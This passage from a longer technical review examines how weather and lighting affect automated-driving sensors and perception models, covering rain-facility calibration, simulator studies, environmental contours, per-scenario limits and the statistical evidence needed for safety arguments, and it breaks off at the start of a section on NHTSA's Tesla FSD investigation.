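| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

In six of the seven settings, the rain was lighter than labelled. A vehicle that passes a test at CARISSMA's nominal 50 mm per hour has only been shown to cope with about 31 mm per hour, so an analyst who relies on the label will unknowingly be under-conservative. Verbal grades such as "moderate" and "heavy" are no more reliable. One study reviewed by Xia and colleagues uses 25 mm per hour to represent moderate rain, while heavy rain starts at 7.6 mm per hour in the test robot's analysis sheet.

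Artificial rain can have the right intensity but drops of the wrong size and speed. At a given intensity, the amount of light blocked is inversely proportional to the drops' diameter times their falling speed. If a sprinkler makes drops half as wide and half as fast as natural ones, the same 50 mm per hour blocks four times as much light. Xia and colleagues found many small, slow drops in the facility they studied, possibly because the nozzles turn part of the water into mist. Too fine a spray makes a test too harsh, while too little water makes it too mild, and a facility can have both faults.

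This may explain some odd lidar results. In one climate chamber, the number of lidar points on a target fell as the nominal rain intensity rose, but partly recovered at 120 mm per hour. The experimenters attributed the recovery to differences in nozzle configuration between the settings.

### Equivalent intensity along the sensor's path

Xia and colleagues propose replacing the nominal intensity with an equivalent intensity along the sensor's line of sight. They set their facility to "drizzle" and measured the rain under one group of three nozzles, in an area 2.4 m wide and 7.2 m long. A laser disdrometer recorded drop size and speed at 45 points, arranged in five parallel paths of nine. The researchers interpolated a sixth path between the fourth and fifth.

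For every point, they count the drops in a grid of 32 size classes by 32 speed classes. They compare this grid, M, with the average grid B for natural rain of about the same intensity, which they recorded in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou. The result is a realism score:

score = SSIM(M, B)^ξ · (1 − λ₁e₁ − λ₂e₂).

SSIM is the structural similarity index, which engineers normally use to compare two images. The term e₁ is the share of occupied cells that are empty in natural rain, and e₂ is the share in which the counts differ greatly. A perfect match scores 1. The weights ξ, λ₁ and λ₂ affect the score, but Xia and colleagues don't give their values.

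The equivalent intensity is the average of the local intensities R along the path, weighted by the local scores w:

R_eq = Σ wR / Σ w.

Suppose, using invented figures, that the rain intensity is 10 mm per hour with a score of 0.6 along half of a path, and 20 mm per hour with a score of 0.2 along the other half. The equivalent intensity is then 12.5 mm per hour, compared with a plain average of 15.

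Finally, the researchers pointed a lidar at a dummy 20 m away and compared the number of points on the dummy and their mean reflectivity with readings from the same type of lidar and dummy in natural rain. If the readings fall outside the range for natural rain, the uncertainty of the equivalent intensity increases.

| Path | Mean intensity (mm per hour) | Equivalent intensity (mm per hour) | Realism score | Lidar readings compared with natural rain |
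|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 11.0 | 8.4 ± 0.95 | 0.49 | Too many points |
| II | 15.8 | 13.2 ± 1.75 | 0.23 | Near or below the lower limit |
| III | 15.2 | 13.0 ± 1.55 | 0.25 | Near or below the lower limit |
| IV | 11.3 | 11.5 ± 0.31 | 0.43 | Close |
| V | 6.4 | 5.5 ± 0.87 | 0.69 | Far too many points |
| VI | 8.9 | 8.3 ± 0.34 | 0.46 | Close |

All of this rain came from the "drizzle" setting, yet on five of the six paths the average intensity was above the robot sheet's limit for heavy rain. Moving the line of sight sideways by less than 2.4 m lowered the average from 15.8 to 6.4 mm per hour.

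Paths II and III had the most water, the drops least like natural rain and the weakest lidar readings, as one would expect if fine spray blocks extra light. Path V doesn't fit this explanation, because its drops were the most natural but the lidar registered far more points on the dummy than in natural rain. Drop realism alone therefore doesn't predict how a lidar will respond. Xia and colleagues recommend paths IV and VI, which do reasonably well on all criteria.

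A much simpler measure would have picked the same two paths, because the intensity varies least along them. The uncertainties also look too small. The nine measurements on path IV have a standard deviation of about 1.9 mm per hour, so their mean has a standard error of about 0.6. Xia and colleagues start from 0.18, probably because their formula counts interpolated points as additional measurements. The weighting is also a problem, because giving the unrealistic rain less weight in the average doesn't reduce its effect on the lidar, whose pulse still has to pass through it.

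The natural rain used as the reference reaches only 20 mm per hour, so the method can't yet be used to assess a test at JAMA's 50 mm per hour. Measuring a larger facility in the same detail would also take a lot of work. *The Rain Test Domain* describes an outdoor plant with a wetted area of 600 m², which would need about 1,600 measuring points at the density Xia and colleagues used.

### Detection distances on the Virginia Smart Roads

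The Virginia Smart Roads test site has towers that produce rain along 200 m of road. In *Investigation of ADAS/ADS Sensor and System Response to Rainfall Rate*, Cowan and Stowe (2024) drove towards a car and a dummy pedestrian there, in rain that averaged 21 or 40 mm per hour. The lidars lost about 1% of their range for each millimetre per hour. At 40 mm per hour, two of the cameras lost at least 60% of their detection range, while a camera with dedicated driver-assistance software lost 20% but detected only the car. The radars also lost about 20% of their range for the car, and more for the pedestrian.

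With the lidar figure, an analyst can estimate what a wrong label costs. At a true 50 mm per hour, a lidar with a range of 100 m would be down to 50 m, but in CARISSMA's nominal 50 it would still reach 69 m. (The linear rule can't hold much further, since it predicts a range of zero at 100 mm per hour.)

For cameras, part of the loss comes from lower contrast. In the controlled rain test reported in *The impact of rain on image quality from sensors*, contrast fell by up to 70% at 30 m in rain of 38 mm per hour. With a 70% loss, the contrast of the hypothetical pedestrian in the first section would fall from 0.5 to 0.15, just above the 0.1 that the hypothetical detection software needs.

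Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Perception Characteristics Distance*, tested detection software on images from the same site. They score each detection by multiplying the software's confidence by the overlap between the predicted and the true outline of the object. Their measure is the greatest distance at which this score is still likely enough to exceed a threshold:

distance = max{x : P(score at x > y) > p}.

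*Perception Characteristics Distance* varies both thresholds, y for detection quality and p for detection probability, and averages the results. The table gives the mean over five object detectors, calculated from the results in the paper's supplement, with the lowest and highest detector values in brackets.

| Condition | Car | Dummy pedestrian |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, daylight | 80 m (60–105) | 22 m (14–27) |
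| Rain, daylight | 61 m (43–87) | 19 m (8–35) |
| Rain, night | 23 m (4–37) | 12 m (5–24) |
| Rain, night, streetlights | 29 m (5–37) | 7 m (3–14) |

These distances are averages that include very strict thresholds, so they aren't detection ranges in the ordinary sense. The models date from 2020 to 2024, and nobody retrained them for rain. The comparison between conditions is more informative. Rain in daylight shortened the distance for the car by a quarter, while rain at night shortened it by more than two thirds. Five other models, which trace the outline of an object pixel by pixel, had a distance of zero for the pedestrian in rain on an unlit night.

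Darkness seems to matter more than rain, but the experiment can't confirm this because it didn't include a run on a clear night. If darkness alone cut the detection distance for the car to 30 m, rain would add little at night, but if darkness cut it only to 60 m, the combination would be much worse than either condition alone. Some of the pedestrian results are also odd. Streetlights made detection worse, and one model did better in daytime rain than in clear weather. The dummy wore a plastic poncho, which made it easier to see.

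It isn't clear which rain intensity the distances apply to. The supplement gives two nominal intensities, 20 and 40 mm per hour, which Jiang and colleagues checked with a disdrometer, but they don't report separate results for each. The main text gives 64 mm per hour for all the rain.

### How often such rain falls in Zhengzhou

An analyst who wants to use the Virginia results needs the probability of rain at 20 and 40 mm per hour, measured over minutes rather than hours. Xia and colleagues' reference data from Zhengzhou have this resolution, with more than 10,000 one-minute samples from one continuous year and intensities from 0 to 20 mm per hour. The milder Virginia setting is therefore at the top of this range, and the stronger one is twice the maximum.

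If the samples include every rainy minute, it rained in Zhengzhou for about 170 hours, or 1.9% of the year, and never at 40 mm per hour. If the year is divided into five-minute intervals, each long enough for a cloudburst, the rule from the previous section gives an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the occurrence probability, with 95% confidence. This is above the limit of 10⁻⁵ used in the earlier fog example, so such rain could not be left out under that limit.

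However, Xia and colleagues don't explain whether they excluded minutes with heavier rain, which Zhengzhou does get. In July 2021, its weather station recorded about 200 mm in a single hour, so a bound based on one quiet year would have been far too low that summer.

Radio engineers need similar statistics because rain weakens microwave links. The International Telecommunication Union publishes worldwide maps of the one-minute rain intensity that local rainfall exceeds for 0.01% of an average year. These maps would be a good starting point for carmakers too.

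### A stop sign in 2,000 simulated scenes

A simulator can combine rain with fog, darkness and obstacles at almost no cost. Vassilev, Hasan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception*, used CARLA, a free driving simulator, for a study at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A simulated car drives towards a stop sign at 48 km/h. In the first set of experiments, the researchers varied five parameters, each with three values:

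| Parameter | Values |
|---|---|
| Cloudiness | 0, 33 and 67% |
| Precipitation | 0, 33 and 67% |
| Fog density | 0, 33 and 67% |
| Direction of the sun | 0°, 120° and 240° |
| Height of the sun | −10°, 23° and 57° |

The first set of scenes combines three values for each of five parameters with four degrees of occlusion, from a fully visible sign to a largely hidden one, for a total of 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes. A second set of 1,056 scenes covers the full range of each parameter and adds obstacles such as trees and graffiti.

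Five detection models from 2020 to 2024 each estimate the probability that a given image contains a stop sign. Vassilev and colleagues set probabilities below 0.2 to zero, then calculate the mean and standard deviation. The car passes if the mean reaches 0.75 before the sign is 25.55 m away, the stopping distance on a dry road, and the mean then stays at or above 0.75.

The standard deviation of the models' outputs measures their disagreement. If four models give 0.9 and one gives 0, the mean is 0.72 and the standard deviation is 0.36. High disagreement is a useful warning, but low disagreement can mean that every model has missed the sign. In a test with a real car at 40 km/h, a person stood in front of the sign, and all five models gave almost zero until the car was inside its stopping distance.

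Disagreement was greatest with the densest fog and the lowest sun. Both give the camera less information, since fog reduces contrast with distance and the sun's height largely determines how bright the scene is. A sun at −10° is below the horizon, so "low sun" here means night, not glare. The ranking also depends on the chosen values, because the sun's height ranges from night to bright day, while precipitation stops at two thirds of the scale.

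In one scene of the second set, Vassilev and colleagues describe a sun straight ahead at −10° as severe glare. A real sun 10° below the horizon can't cause glare, so the scene doesn't test that condition. The researchers acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather effects and that its images are not photorealistic.

### Extreme weather or a parked ambulance

Experiments 156 and 117 show that looking for the worst case by making the weather more severe can be misleading. Experiment 156 has full cloud, maximum precipitation, 57% fog and a sun 10° above the horizon, and a tree partly hides the sign. In experiment 117, the weather is clear and a parked ambulance partly hides the sign. The table also includes three other scenes with the ambulance.

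| Experiment | Weather and light | Obstacle | Mean probability at 25.55 m | Lastingly above 0.75 from about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Clear, daytime | Ambulance | 0 | 13.5 m |
| 325 | Heavy rain, night | Ambulance | Almost 0 | 12.5 m |
| 330 | Heavy rain, some cloud, daytime | Ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
| 689 | Cloud, rain and fog, night | Ambulance | Almost 0 | 11–12 m |
| 156 | Everything extreme except the fog | Tree | 0.70 | 8 m |

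At the stopping distance, the extreme-weather scene nearly passes, while the good-weather scene fails completely. Experiment 156 is worse in another respect, because the models' confidence rises and collapses again until the car is 8 m from the sign. The obstacles differ, so these two scenes alone can't separate the effects of weather and obstacle.

The four scenes with the ambulance allow a cleaner comparison. Adding rain, fog and darkness delays reliable detection by only one to two and a half metres, probably because the ambulance blocks the view until the car is close, whatever the weather. In Zhu's terms, this blocking is an interaction between objects.

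Rain also has an effect that the pass mark ignores. Vassilev and colleagues calculate the stopping distance from the speed v in km/h, the response time r and the friction coefficient f:

d = vr/3.6 + v²/(250f).

With a response time of one second and a dry road (f = 0.75), a car can stop within 13.5 m from 31 km/h and within 11.5 m from 27 km/h. On a wet road (f = 0.25), it can stop within 11.5 m only from 20 km/h. The loss of grip therefore lowers the safe speed more than the later detection does. The researchers' example gives a stopping distance of 51 m on a wet road at 48 km/h, but they use the dry distance of 25.55 m even in maximum rain.

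The simulator's percentages have no physical units, so it is also impossible to tell how often such weather occurs. The researchers included every combination of the chosen values in the first set, so the share of scenes that fail isn't a hazard rate. To get one, they would have to weight each scene by how likely it is to occur.

### How likely two conditions are together

Some of the extremes in experiment 156 conflict with each other. Full cloud hides the sun, so a low sun darkens the scene but causes no glare. Dense fog often forms on calm, clear nights, whereas very heavy rain usually comes from tall storm clouds with strong air currents. A test with every factor at its maximum may therefore represent weather that hardly ever occurs.

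Treating the factors as independent can be too lenient, as with the fog and the pedestrians in the first section. For illustration, if there is fog 1% of the time and a low sun 5% of the time, assuming independence gives a joint probability of 0.05%. But fog that forms overnight is often thickest around sunrise. If fog is present in 5% of low-sun hours, the joint probability is 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%, five times as high.

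For rain and glare, by contrast, assuming independence overestimates how often they occur together. If heavy rain falls 0.1% of the time, independence gives 0.005% for heavy rain with a low sun. If clouds hide the sun for 99% of that time, the car could meet both heavy rain and glare only 0.00005% of the time (these figures are also invented).

Without data on how often two conditions occur together, an analyst can still use the frequency of the rarer one as an upper bound. For fog and low sun, this bound is 1%. It holds however the two conditions depend on each other, but here it is four times the assumed true value and 20 times the value under independence.

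### Environmental contours

Designers of offshore platforms have the same problem with waves. The load on a platform depends on both the height and period of the waves, and the highest waves don't necessarily have the most damaging period. Designers therefore look for equally rare combinations of height and period and check the structure against each. These combinations form a line called an environmental contour. Steven Winterstein and colleagues published the best-known method for drawing it in 1993.

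For a camera, the two factors could be fog density x₁ and darkness x₂. The analyst first estimates how fog density is distributed, F₁, and how darkness is distributed at each fog density, F₂. Both factors are then converted to standard normal units, which express how far out a value would lie on a bell curve:

u₁ = Φ⁻¹(F₁(x₁)), u₂ = Φ⁻¹(F₂(x₂ | x₁)),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the bell curve. The dependence between fog and darkness enters through F₂. In the new units, the contour is a circle with the radius

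β = Φ⁻¹(1 − p).

For p = 10⁻⁴, or 2.4 minutes in 400 hours of driving, the radius is 3.72. Converting the circle back gives the contour in terms of fog and darkness. The combinations on the contour are "equally rare" in the sense that the region beyond any tangent to the circle has probability p.

An analyst who instead combines the 10⁻⁴ values of both factors gets the point (3.72, 3.72). If the factors are independent, this point lies √2 × 3.72 = 5.26 units from the centre. The probability beyond the line through this point, perpendicular to the direction from the centre, is only 7 × 10⁻⁸, about 1/1,400 of the intended probability. On the contour, two equally severe factors would each be at 2.63, a value that each exceeds about once in 230 cases instead of once in 10,000.

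The gap widens with more factors because the contour's radius stays at 3.72 while the stacked point moves outwards, reaching 8.3 with five independent factors.

If the two factors are correlated, the result changes. The table assumes that both follow a bell curve and are equally severe.

| Correlation | Each factor on the contour | How often each factor exceeds this value | Distance of the stacked extremes |
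|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1.86 | 1 in 32 | 7.44 |
| 0 | 2.63 | 1 in 230 | 5.26 |
| 0.5 | 3.22 | 1 in 1,600 | 4.29 |
| 1 | 3.72 | 1 in 10,000 | 3.72 |

Combining the extreme values of all the factors is correct only if the factors always rise together. If their correlation is 0.5, an analyst who assumes independence would test at 2.63 instead of 3.22, and the test would be too mild.

The next step is to find the point on the contour where the system performs worst. Suppose a camera detects a pedestrian at 100 − 12u₁ − 6u₂ metres (an invented formula). At the stacked point, this distance is 33 m. The worst point on the contour is u₁ = 3.33 and u₂ = 1.66, very dense fog in moderate darkness, where the detection distance is 50 m. The test robot's stopping formula gives 40 m at 50 km/h, so the camera would fail at the stacked point but pass at the worst point on the contour.

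The contour method works only if the dangerous combinations lie outside the contour, on one side of a fairly straight line. Experiment 117 did not meet this requirement, because the models failed in mild weather that any contour would enclose. Hidden objects therefore need separate tests. Perception is also partly random, so a camera may miss a pedestrian in conditions where it usually detects them. Offshore engineers face a similar problem because the highest load varies between storms of the same severity, and they often enlarge the contour to allow for this. To calculate a total hazard rate, an analyst would still have to add up the hazard from all conditions, including the mild ones.

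None of the perception tests above uses environmental contours to select weather conditions. The closest equivalent in automated driving is JAMA's joint distribution for vehicles that cut in.

Fog and sun would be a practical combination to start with. Weather stations record visibility with the time of day, and the sun's height follows from the time and place, so existing records contain the joint distribution. To test the chosen combinations in CARLA, engineers would have to convert its fog percentages into metres of visibility. They could measure how quickly contrast falls with distance in the simulated images and apply Koschmieder's law. If the sign's contrast at 25 m were 22% of its value close up (another invented figure), the visibility would be about 50 m, where JAMA's fog range ends.

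## One limit for every situation or one for each

An environmental contour gives one set of weather limits for every manoeuvre. But fog that hardly matters on an empty straight road may be too thick for squeezing past a parked van. Manufacturers can instead set a separate limit for each manoeuvre or each kind of weather. Two studies from 2026 show what separate limits could gain and how much evidence they require.

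### A driving model under image noise

Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026), in *When and How Severely*, studied Alpamayo R1, a driving model with 10 billion parameters from NVIDIA, where both work. This vision-language-action model uses camera images and the car's recent movement to predict the car's path over the next 6.4 seconds as 64 points. It also writes a short explanation, for instance that the car should slow down because the vehicle ahead is braking. The researchers ran it on 1,996 recorded driving clips and measured the average distance between the predicted points and the path the car took. With undisturbed images, this error was 2.00 m.

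They then changed every pixel by a random amount. The noise level is the standard deviation of these changes. They used levels of 10, 30, 50 and 70, where pixel values in ordinary images run from 0 to 255. *Lost in Fog* (Priyadershi and Frtunikj, 2026), an earlier paper on the same clips, compares level 10 to the normal noise of a camera chip and level 70 to the noise of a camera that strongly amplifies a weak signal in the dark.

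The limit for a scenario is the highest of the four levels at which the mean error stays less than 15% above the error without noise. To see how much each limit depended on the choice of clips, the researchers drew 10,000 random samples from the clips and recalculated the limit for each sample. The intervals in the table cover 95% of the results.

| Scenario | Clips | Error without noise | Error allowed | Noise limit | 95% interval |
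|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the lane | 213 | 1.31 m | 1.51 m | 50 | 10–70 |
| Following a vehicle | 475 | 1.75 m | 2.01 m | 50 | 30–70 |
| Passing | 177 | 1.54 m | 1.77 m | 70 | 30–70 |
| Turning right | 40 | 3.11 m | 3.58 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Stop signal | 302 | 2.47 m | 2.84 m | 70 | 50–70 |
| Intersection | 344 | 2.12 m | 2.44 m | 70 | 50–70 |

For all clips together, the limit is 50. Priyadershi and Frtunikj call this overly conservative for the last four scenarios, which still met the criterion at the highest level tested. A manufacturer who switched the system off above level 50 would also switch it off at intersections, where the model could handle at least 40% more noise. For keeping the lane and following a vehicle, the separate limits are also 50. In a seventh scenario, steering slightly to the right around an obstacle, the limit was only 30, so the overall limit would be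 too lenient. The researchers had only seven clips of this scenario and treat it as a pilot result.

They attribute the differences to the precision each manoeuvre needs. A traffic light has high contrast and remains visible in a noisy image, whereas following a vehicle requires a continuous estimate of its distance. Steering past a parked car requires locating the lane boundary to within centimetres. If they are right, engineers cannot use a scene's complexity to judge how much noise the model will tolerate.

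The gap between the overall limit and the four looser ones is less certain than it looks. On the clips that belong to one of the seven scenarios, the mean error at level 70 was 2.214 m, which is 5 mm more than the criterion allowed, so the overall limit is 50 rather than 70. The researchers report that the gap persists if they allow an increase of 10% or 20% instead of 15%. But at 20% the allowed error would be about 2.30 m, so the overall limit would rise to 70, and no scenario could have a higher limit on this scale.

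All six intervals include both 50 and 70, so the data don't establish that any of these scenarios differs from the overall limit. A cautious analyst would use the lower end of each interval, which is 10 for keeping the lane, 30 for following and passing, and 50 for the other three. The overall limit of 50 would then be too lenient for three scenarios and too strict for none.

The criterion also allows larger increases in error in scenarios where the model is already less accurate. An increase of 15% is 0.37 m at stop signals but only 0.26 m when following a vehicle. In their earlier paper, Priyadershi and Frtunikj found that disturbances raised the mean error by up to 0.36 m at stop signals and 0.34 m when following. The model would therefore pass at stop signals and fail when following a vehicle, although the increases are almost the same.

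### Severity bands

A noise limit doesn't show how large the car's errors are beyond it. To measure this, Priyadershi and Frtunikj compared the path predicted from disturbed images with the path predicted from clean ones. They disturbed the images with noise, darkening, brightening and two densities of simulated fog, which gave 15,968 comparisons. In 5,443 of them, the wording of the explanation changed, and the two paths were 21.8 m apart on average, compared with 4.1 m when the wording stayed the same.

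These distances combine all 64 points. If the researchers used the usual formula, the square root of the summed squares, dividing by √64 = 8 gives the typical distance at a single point. For the 21.8 m distance, that would be about 2.7 m.

The researchers fitted a mixture of bell curves to the 5,443 distances, and six curves fit best. Each curve represents a severity band.

| Band | Mean distance over all points | Typical distance per point | Share of changed cases |
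|---|---|---|---|
| C0 | 5.3 m | 0.7 m | 35% |
| C1 | 16.0 m | 2.0 m | 31% |
| C2 | 29.4 m | 3.7 m | 17% |
| C3 | 47.2 m | 5.9 m | 11% |
| C4 | 76.0 m | 9.5 m | 4% |
| C5 | 124.2 m | 15.5 m | 1% |

Two disturbances with similar average distances can put different shares of cases in the top bands, C4 and C5. Among the changed cases, noise at level 70 gave an average distance of 23.3 m and put 7.5% in those bands, while brighter images gave an average of 21.0 m and put 4.9% there.

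The share of changed cases that fall into C4 or C5 differs even more between scenarios. It is 11.8% at stop signals, where the noise limit is loose, and only 2.9% for lane keeping, where the limit is tighter. A wrong choice between stopping and driving on changes the whole path, while a misjudged lane boundary usually causes a small deviation. Priyadershi and Frtunikj therefore propose that the ODD contain two values for each scenario, the noise limit and the share of severe cases.

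That share applies only when the explanation has changed, so an analyst has to multiply it by how often that happens. The explanation changed in 25% of the comparisons at stop signals and 36% of those at intersections. Severe cases therefore make up 2.9% of all comparisons at stop signals and 3.1% at intersections, even though the share in the proposed ODD entry is lower for intersections (8.8%). Neither figure is a hazard rate, because the researchers had no data on collisions and a path that differs from the clean prediction isn't necessarily dangerous.

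### What image noise stands for

Image noise is only a partial stand-in for weather and light because it affects all pixels alike, unlike fog or glare. Simulated fog with a visibility of about 100 m raised the mean error by 0.09 m, less than noise at level 50 did. The fog had the largest effect at stop signals and when passing, two of the scenarios with the loosest noise limits, so engineers can't use a scenario's noise limit as a guide to its fog limit. The researchers disturbed each frame independently, and the predicted path had no influence on later images. The tests therefore couldn't show errors building up from one moment to the next, as they could on the road.

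An analyst can't look up how often noise level 50 occurs either. *FogDrive* (2026), a collection of simulated driving scenes, is more useful here because it contains each scene in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 m, which an analyst can compare with weather records. Simulated weather may still be misleading. *Failure or Drift?* (2026) compares two programs that track a camera's movement. Simulated rain and fog correctly indicated which program would do better in real rain and in winter, but simulated changes in brightness and contrast indicated the wrong one for a cloudy evening. None of the simulations predicted the size of the real error.

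### Carrying a performance target into rain

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested whether a lidar detector that meets a target in one condition also meets it in another. The detector draws three-dimensional boxes around cars in a lidar scan. Some boxes contain no car or have the wrong position or size, and the vehicle may then brake for something that doesn't exist.

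Four separately trained neural networks propose the boxes. The system measures the uncertainty of each detection, either by how much the four boxes differ or by the networks' confidence scores for an object being there. It rejects detections whose uncertainty is above a threshold. The performance target is to keep the share of wrong boxes among the accepted ones, averaged over all frames (single lidar scans), at or below a limit α.

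Engineers use recorded data to choose a threshold that meets the target with a probability of at least 95%. This guarantee covers only data that resemble the recordings. Patel and Jung therefore take a threshold chosen in one condition, such as clear weather, and apply it unchanged to recordings from another, such as rain. They then calculate a 95% confidence interval for the share of wrong boxes in the new recordings and compare it with α. The intervals in the table are invented examples for α = 10%.

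| Outcome in rain | Example interval | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Applicable | 4% to 8% | Use the threshold in rain, if enough real cars still get through |
| Not applicable | 12% to 20% | Choose a separate threshold for rain or a common one, restrict the ODD or the function, or add a safeguard elsewhere in the system |
| Not determined | 6% to 14% | Record more data and treat rain as unverified |
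| No threshold selected | None, because even the strictest threshold failed in clear weather | Record more data in clear weather, or ask for a higher α |

The 5% chance of error is split between the two ends of the interval. If the target doesn't hold in rain, the probability of wrongly calling it applicable is at most 2.5%, and the same limit applies to the opposite mistake. A safety argument that relies on ten outcomes at once has to divide the 5% by ten. An outcome of "not determined" can't be counted as "applicable", because the true share may well be above the limit.

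### Results for distance, rain and a second dataset

Patel and Jung used two public collections of driving recordings, KITTI and nuScenes, each with its own trained detector. They transferred thresholds between near and far distances, between clear weather and rain, and between the two collections. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with exploratory limits of 5% and 10%.

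They counted every frame as independent and reached a decision, applicable or not applicable, in 168 of 240 outcomes. The 240 include five random divisions of the same data. At the 10% limit, thresholds chosen at near distance failed at far distance, and thresholds chosen in clear weather failed in rain. Both failures occurred for at least one of the two uncertainty measures on at least four of the five divisions. In the opposite directions, the thresholds met the target every time. At the 1% limit, no threshold failed when transferred between clear weather and rain, but one of the thresholds from nuScenes failed on KITTI in all five divisions.

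A threshold chosen in the harder condition is not automatically safe in milder ones. One threshold chosen at far distance failed at near distance on three of the five divisions at the 1% limit. The uncertainty values lay on a different part of the scale at near distance, so the threshold let more of the wrong boxes through.

Rain shows another way for a transfer to fail. Let w be the share of wrong boxes before the threshold is applied, and let the threshold accept a fraction a of the correct boxes and b of the wrong ones. The share of wrong boxes among all accepted ones is then

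share = b·w / (b·w + a·(1 − w)).

In clear weather, w was 33% and the share was 12%, which implies that b/a was about 0.28. In rain, w rose to 42%. With the same b/a, the formula gives 17%, which matches what Patel and Jung measured. The uncertainty values separated correct from wrong boxes as well in rain as in clear weather, and the share rose because there were more wrong boxes. The average over frames, to which the target applies, rose further, from 9% to 17%, because the wrong boxes were also spread differently over the frames.

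Developers often summarise this separation as the probability that a randomly chosen wrong box has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one. In rain this figure rose slightly, from 0.844 to 0.856, so a developer who checked only this would have missed the problem. Rain may not have been the cause. The researchers counted a scene as rainy if its description contained the word "rain". The descriptions don't give the rain's intensity, and the rainy scenes also differed from the others in location and traffic.

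Where a transferred threshold did meet the 1% limit, it rejected at least 71% of the correct boxes. A frame in which the system rejects every box counts as having no wrong boxes, so a detector can meet the target by reporting almost nothing. On nuScenes, the four networks together found only 40% of the marked cars before any boxes were rejected, and keeping 29% of those would leave about 12% of the marked cars. Patel and Jung therefore call for a second target that limits missed objects.

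### Why consecutive frames are not independent

Most of the 168 decisions do not count as independent evidence, because the frames depend on one another. Consecutive annotated frames in nuScenes are half a second apart and show the same cars from nearly the same position. If the detector misplaces a box in one frame, it will probably misplace it in the next, so the second error adds little information.

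*Effective Sample Size and Generalization Bounds for Temporal Networks* (2025) gives a standard approximation for a series in which neighbouring values have the correlation ρ:

N_effective ≈ N · (1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ).

At ρ = 0.8, 18,000 observations carry as much information as 2,000 independent ones. If the 414 rain frames in one of Patel and Jung's test sets had this correlation (an assumption for illustration), they would count as 46 independent ones. The true number may be even lower, because all frames of a scene share the same road and weather, and this similarity doesn't fade within a 20-second scene.

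Patel and Jung repeated the evaluation with each whole recording as one unit. Only 5 of the 240 outcomes then gave a decision, all of them "applicable" at the 10% limit. The data no longer showed that any threshold fails in rain, or that any meets a target limit there. The number of independent recordings needed follows from the reasoning behind the 3/n bound:

n ≥ ln δ′ / ln(1 − α),

where δ′ is 5% for choosing a threshold and 2.5% for testing it. For a limit of 1%, engineers need 299 recordings to choose the threshold and another 368 to test it, for each condition, and more if any recording contains an accepted wrong box. The validation part of nuScenes has 150 scenes, 24 of them with rain in daylight. Each rain test used at most 12 scenes, which could at best show that the share of wrong boxes is below about 26%.

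The study of the driving model has a milder form of the same problem. The 602 changed explanations at stop signals come from at most 302 clips, because the researchers tested each clip under eight disturbances. The explanation changed under all eight for 2.5% of all clips and under none for 26.5%.

### Separate limits and the cost of recognising conditions

An average over all conditions can hide a dangerous one. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, calculated how many pedestrians a camera detector finds in a large set of road images. It found 65% overall and 65% on clear days, but only 5 of 22 (23%) in fog at dawn or dusk. If the 22 cases are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that last figure is 8% to 45%. These cases are enough to show that the detector performs worse in such fog, but far too few to set a limit for those conditions.

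Separate limits also make the safety argument depend less on how often each kind of weather occurs. Suppose that 0.5% of a detector's accepted boxes are wrong in clear weather and 4% in rain. With rain in 10% of frames, the average is 0.85%, which meets a limit of 1%. In a wetter month with rain in 20% of frames, the average is 1.2%, which fails. A detector that meets the limit separately in clear weather and in rain also meets it in any mixture of the two, provided that the recordings represent each kind of weather well.

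However, the amount of data needed grows quickly with the number of combinations. Two distances, two kinds of weather and two levels of light give eight combinations. A safety argument that relies on all eight has to divide the permitted error by eight, which raises the requirement for a 1% limit from 667 to 1,079 recordings per combination, or 8,632 in total. At 20 seconds each, these add up to only 48 hours, but they have to come from separate occasions, and it may take a long time to find rain at night in the right place.

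The car must also determine which limit applies. For distance, it can use the position of the box. For weather, it needs a rain signal, and Patel and Jung point out that errors in this signal count against the permitted α. Suppose the limit is 10% and a separate rain threshold keeps the share of wrong boxes in rain at 9% (an invented figure), compared with the measured 17% under the clear-weather threshold. If the signal misses a share m of the rainy frames, the average share of wrong boxes in rain is 9% + 8% · m, so the signal may miss at most one rainy frame in eight. If it tends to miss the frames in which the detector does worst, the permitted share is smaller.

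A car may also fail to detect that its perception has degraded, a possibility that US regulators have investigated in Tesla's driver assistance. In their earlier paper, Priyadershi and Frtunikj tested whether a change in the explanation could serve as an alarm for large deviations in the path. At noise level 10, the alarm caught 79% of these deviations and went off in 4% of the harmless cases. At level 70, it caught only 63% and went off in 27% of the harmless cases, so it was least reliable in the worst images. It also requires a prediction from clean images for comparison, which a car in fog doesn't have.

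Recognition errors also affect the test data. If automatic labelling put 22 of the 4,242 clear-day pedestrians in the fog group, the detection rate in fog would appear to rise from 23% to 44%. Herd and colleagues deliberately moved clear-day results into other conditions and saw the same effect, which was strongest in conditions with few genuine observations.

With a common threshold for several conditions, the car doesn't have to recognize which condition it is in, but the threshold has to pass the selection in each of them. For near and far distance, Patel and Jung found that a common threshold never gave the outcome "not applicable", though it accepted fewer correct boxes at near distance than a separate threshold did. A manufacturer might therefore use separate thresholds for distance, which is always available to the car, but use a common one for weather and accept the loss of correct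 boxes until the car's rain signal has been tested as thoroughly as the detector.

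## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's cars have a signal that should warn the driver when the cameras' view is impaired, and the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has been investigating since October 2024 whether it works. The investigation concerns Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that steers, accelerates and brakes using cameras alone. Despite its name, FSD requires the driver to watch the road at all times and take over when the system makes a mistake.

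### From four crashes to nine

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes that happened after a Tesla with FSD on entered an area of sun glare, fog or airborne dust. In one crash the car killed a pedestrian, and another involved a reported injury. The investigation covered about 2.4 million vehicles.

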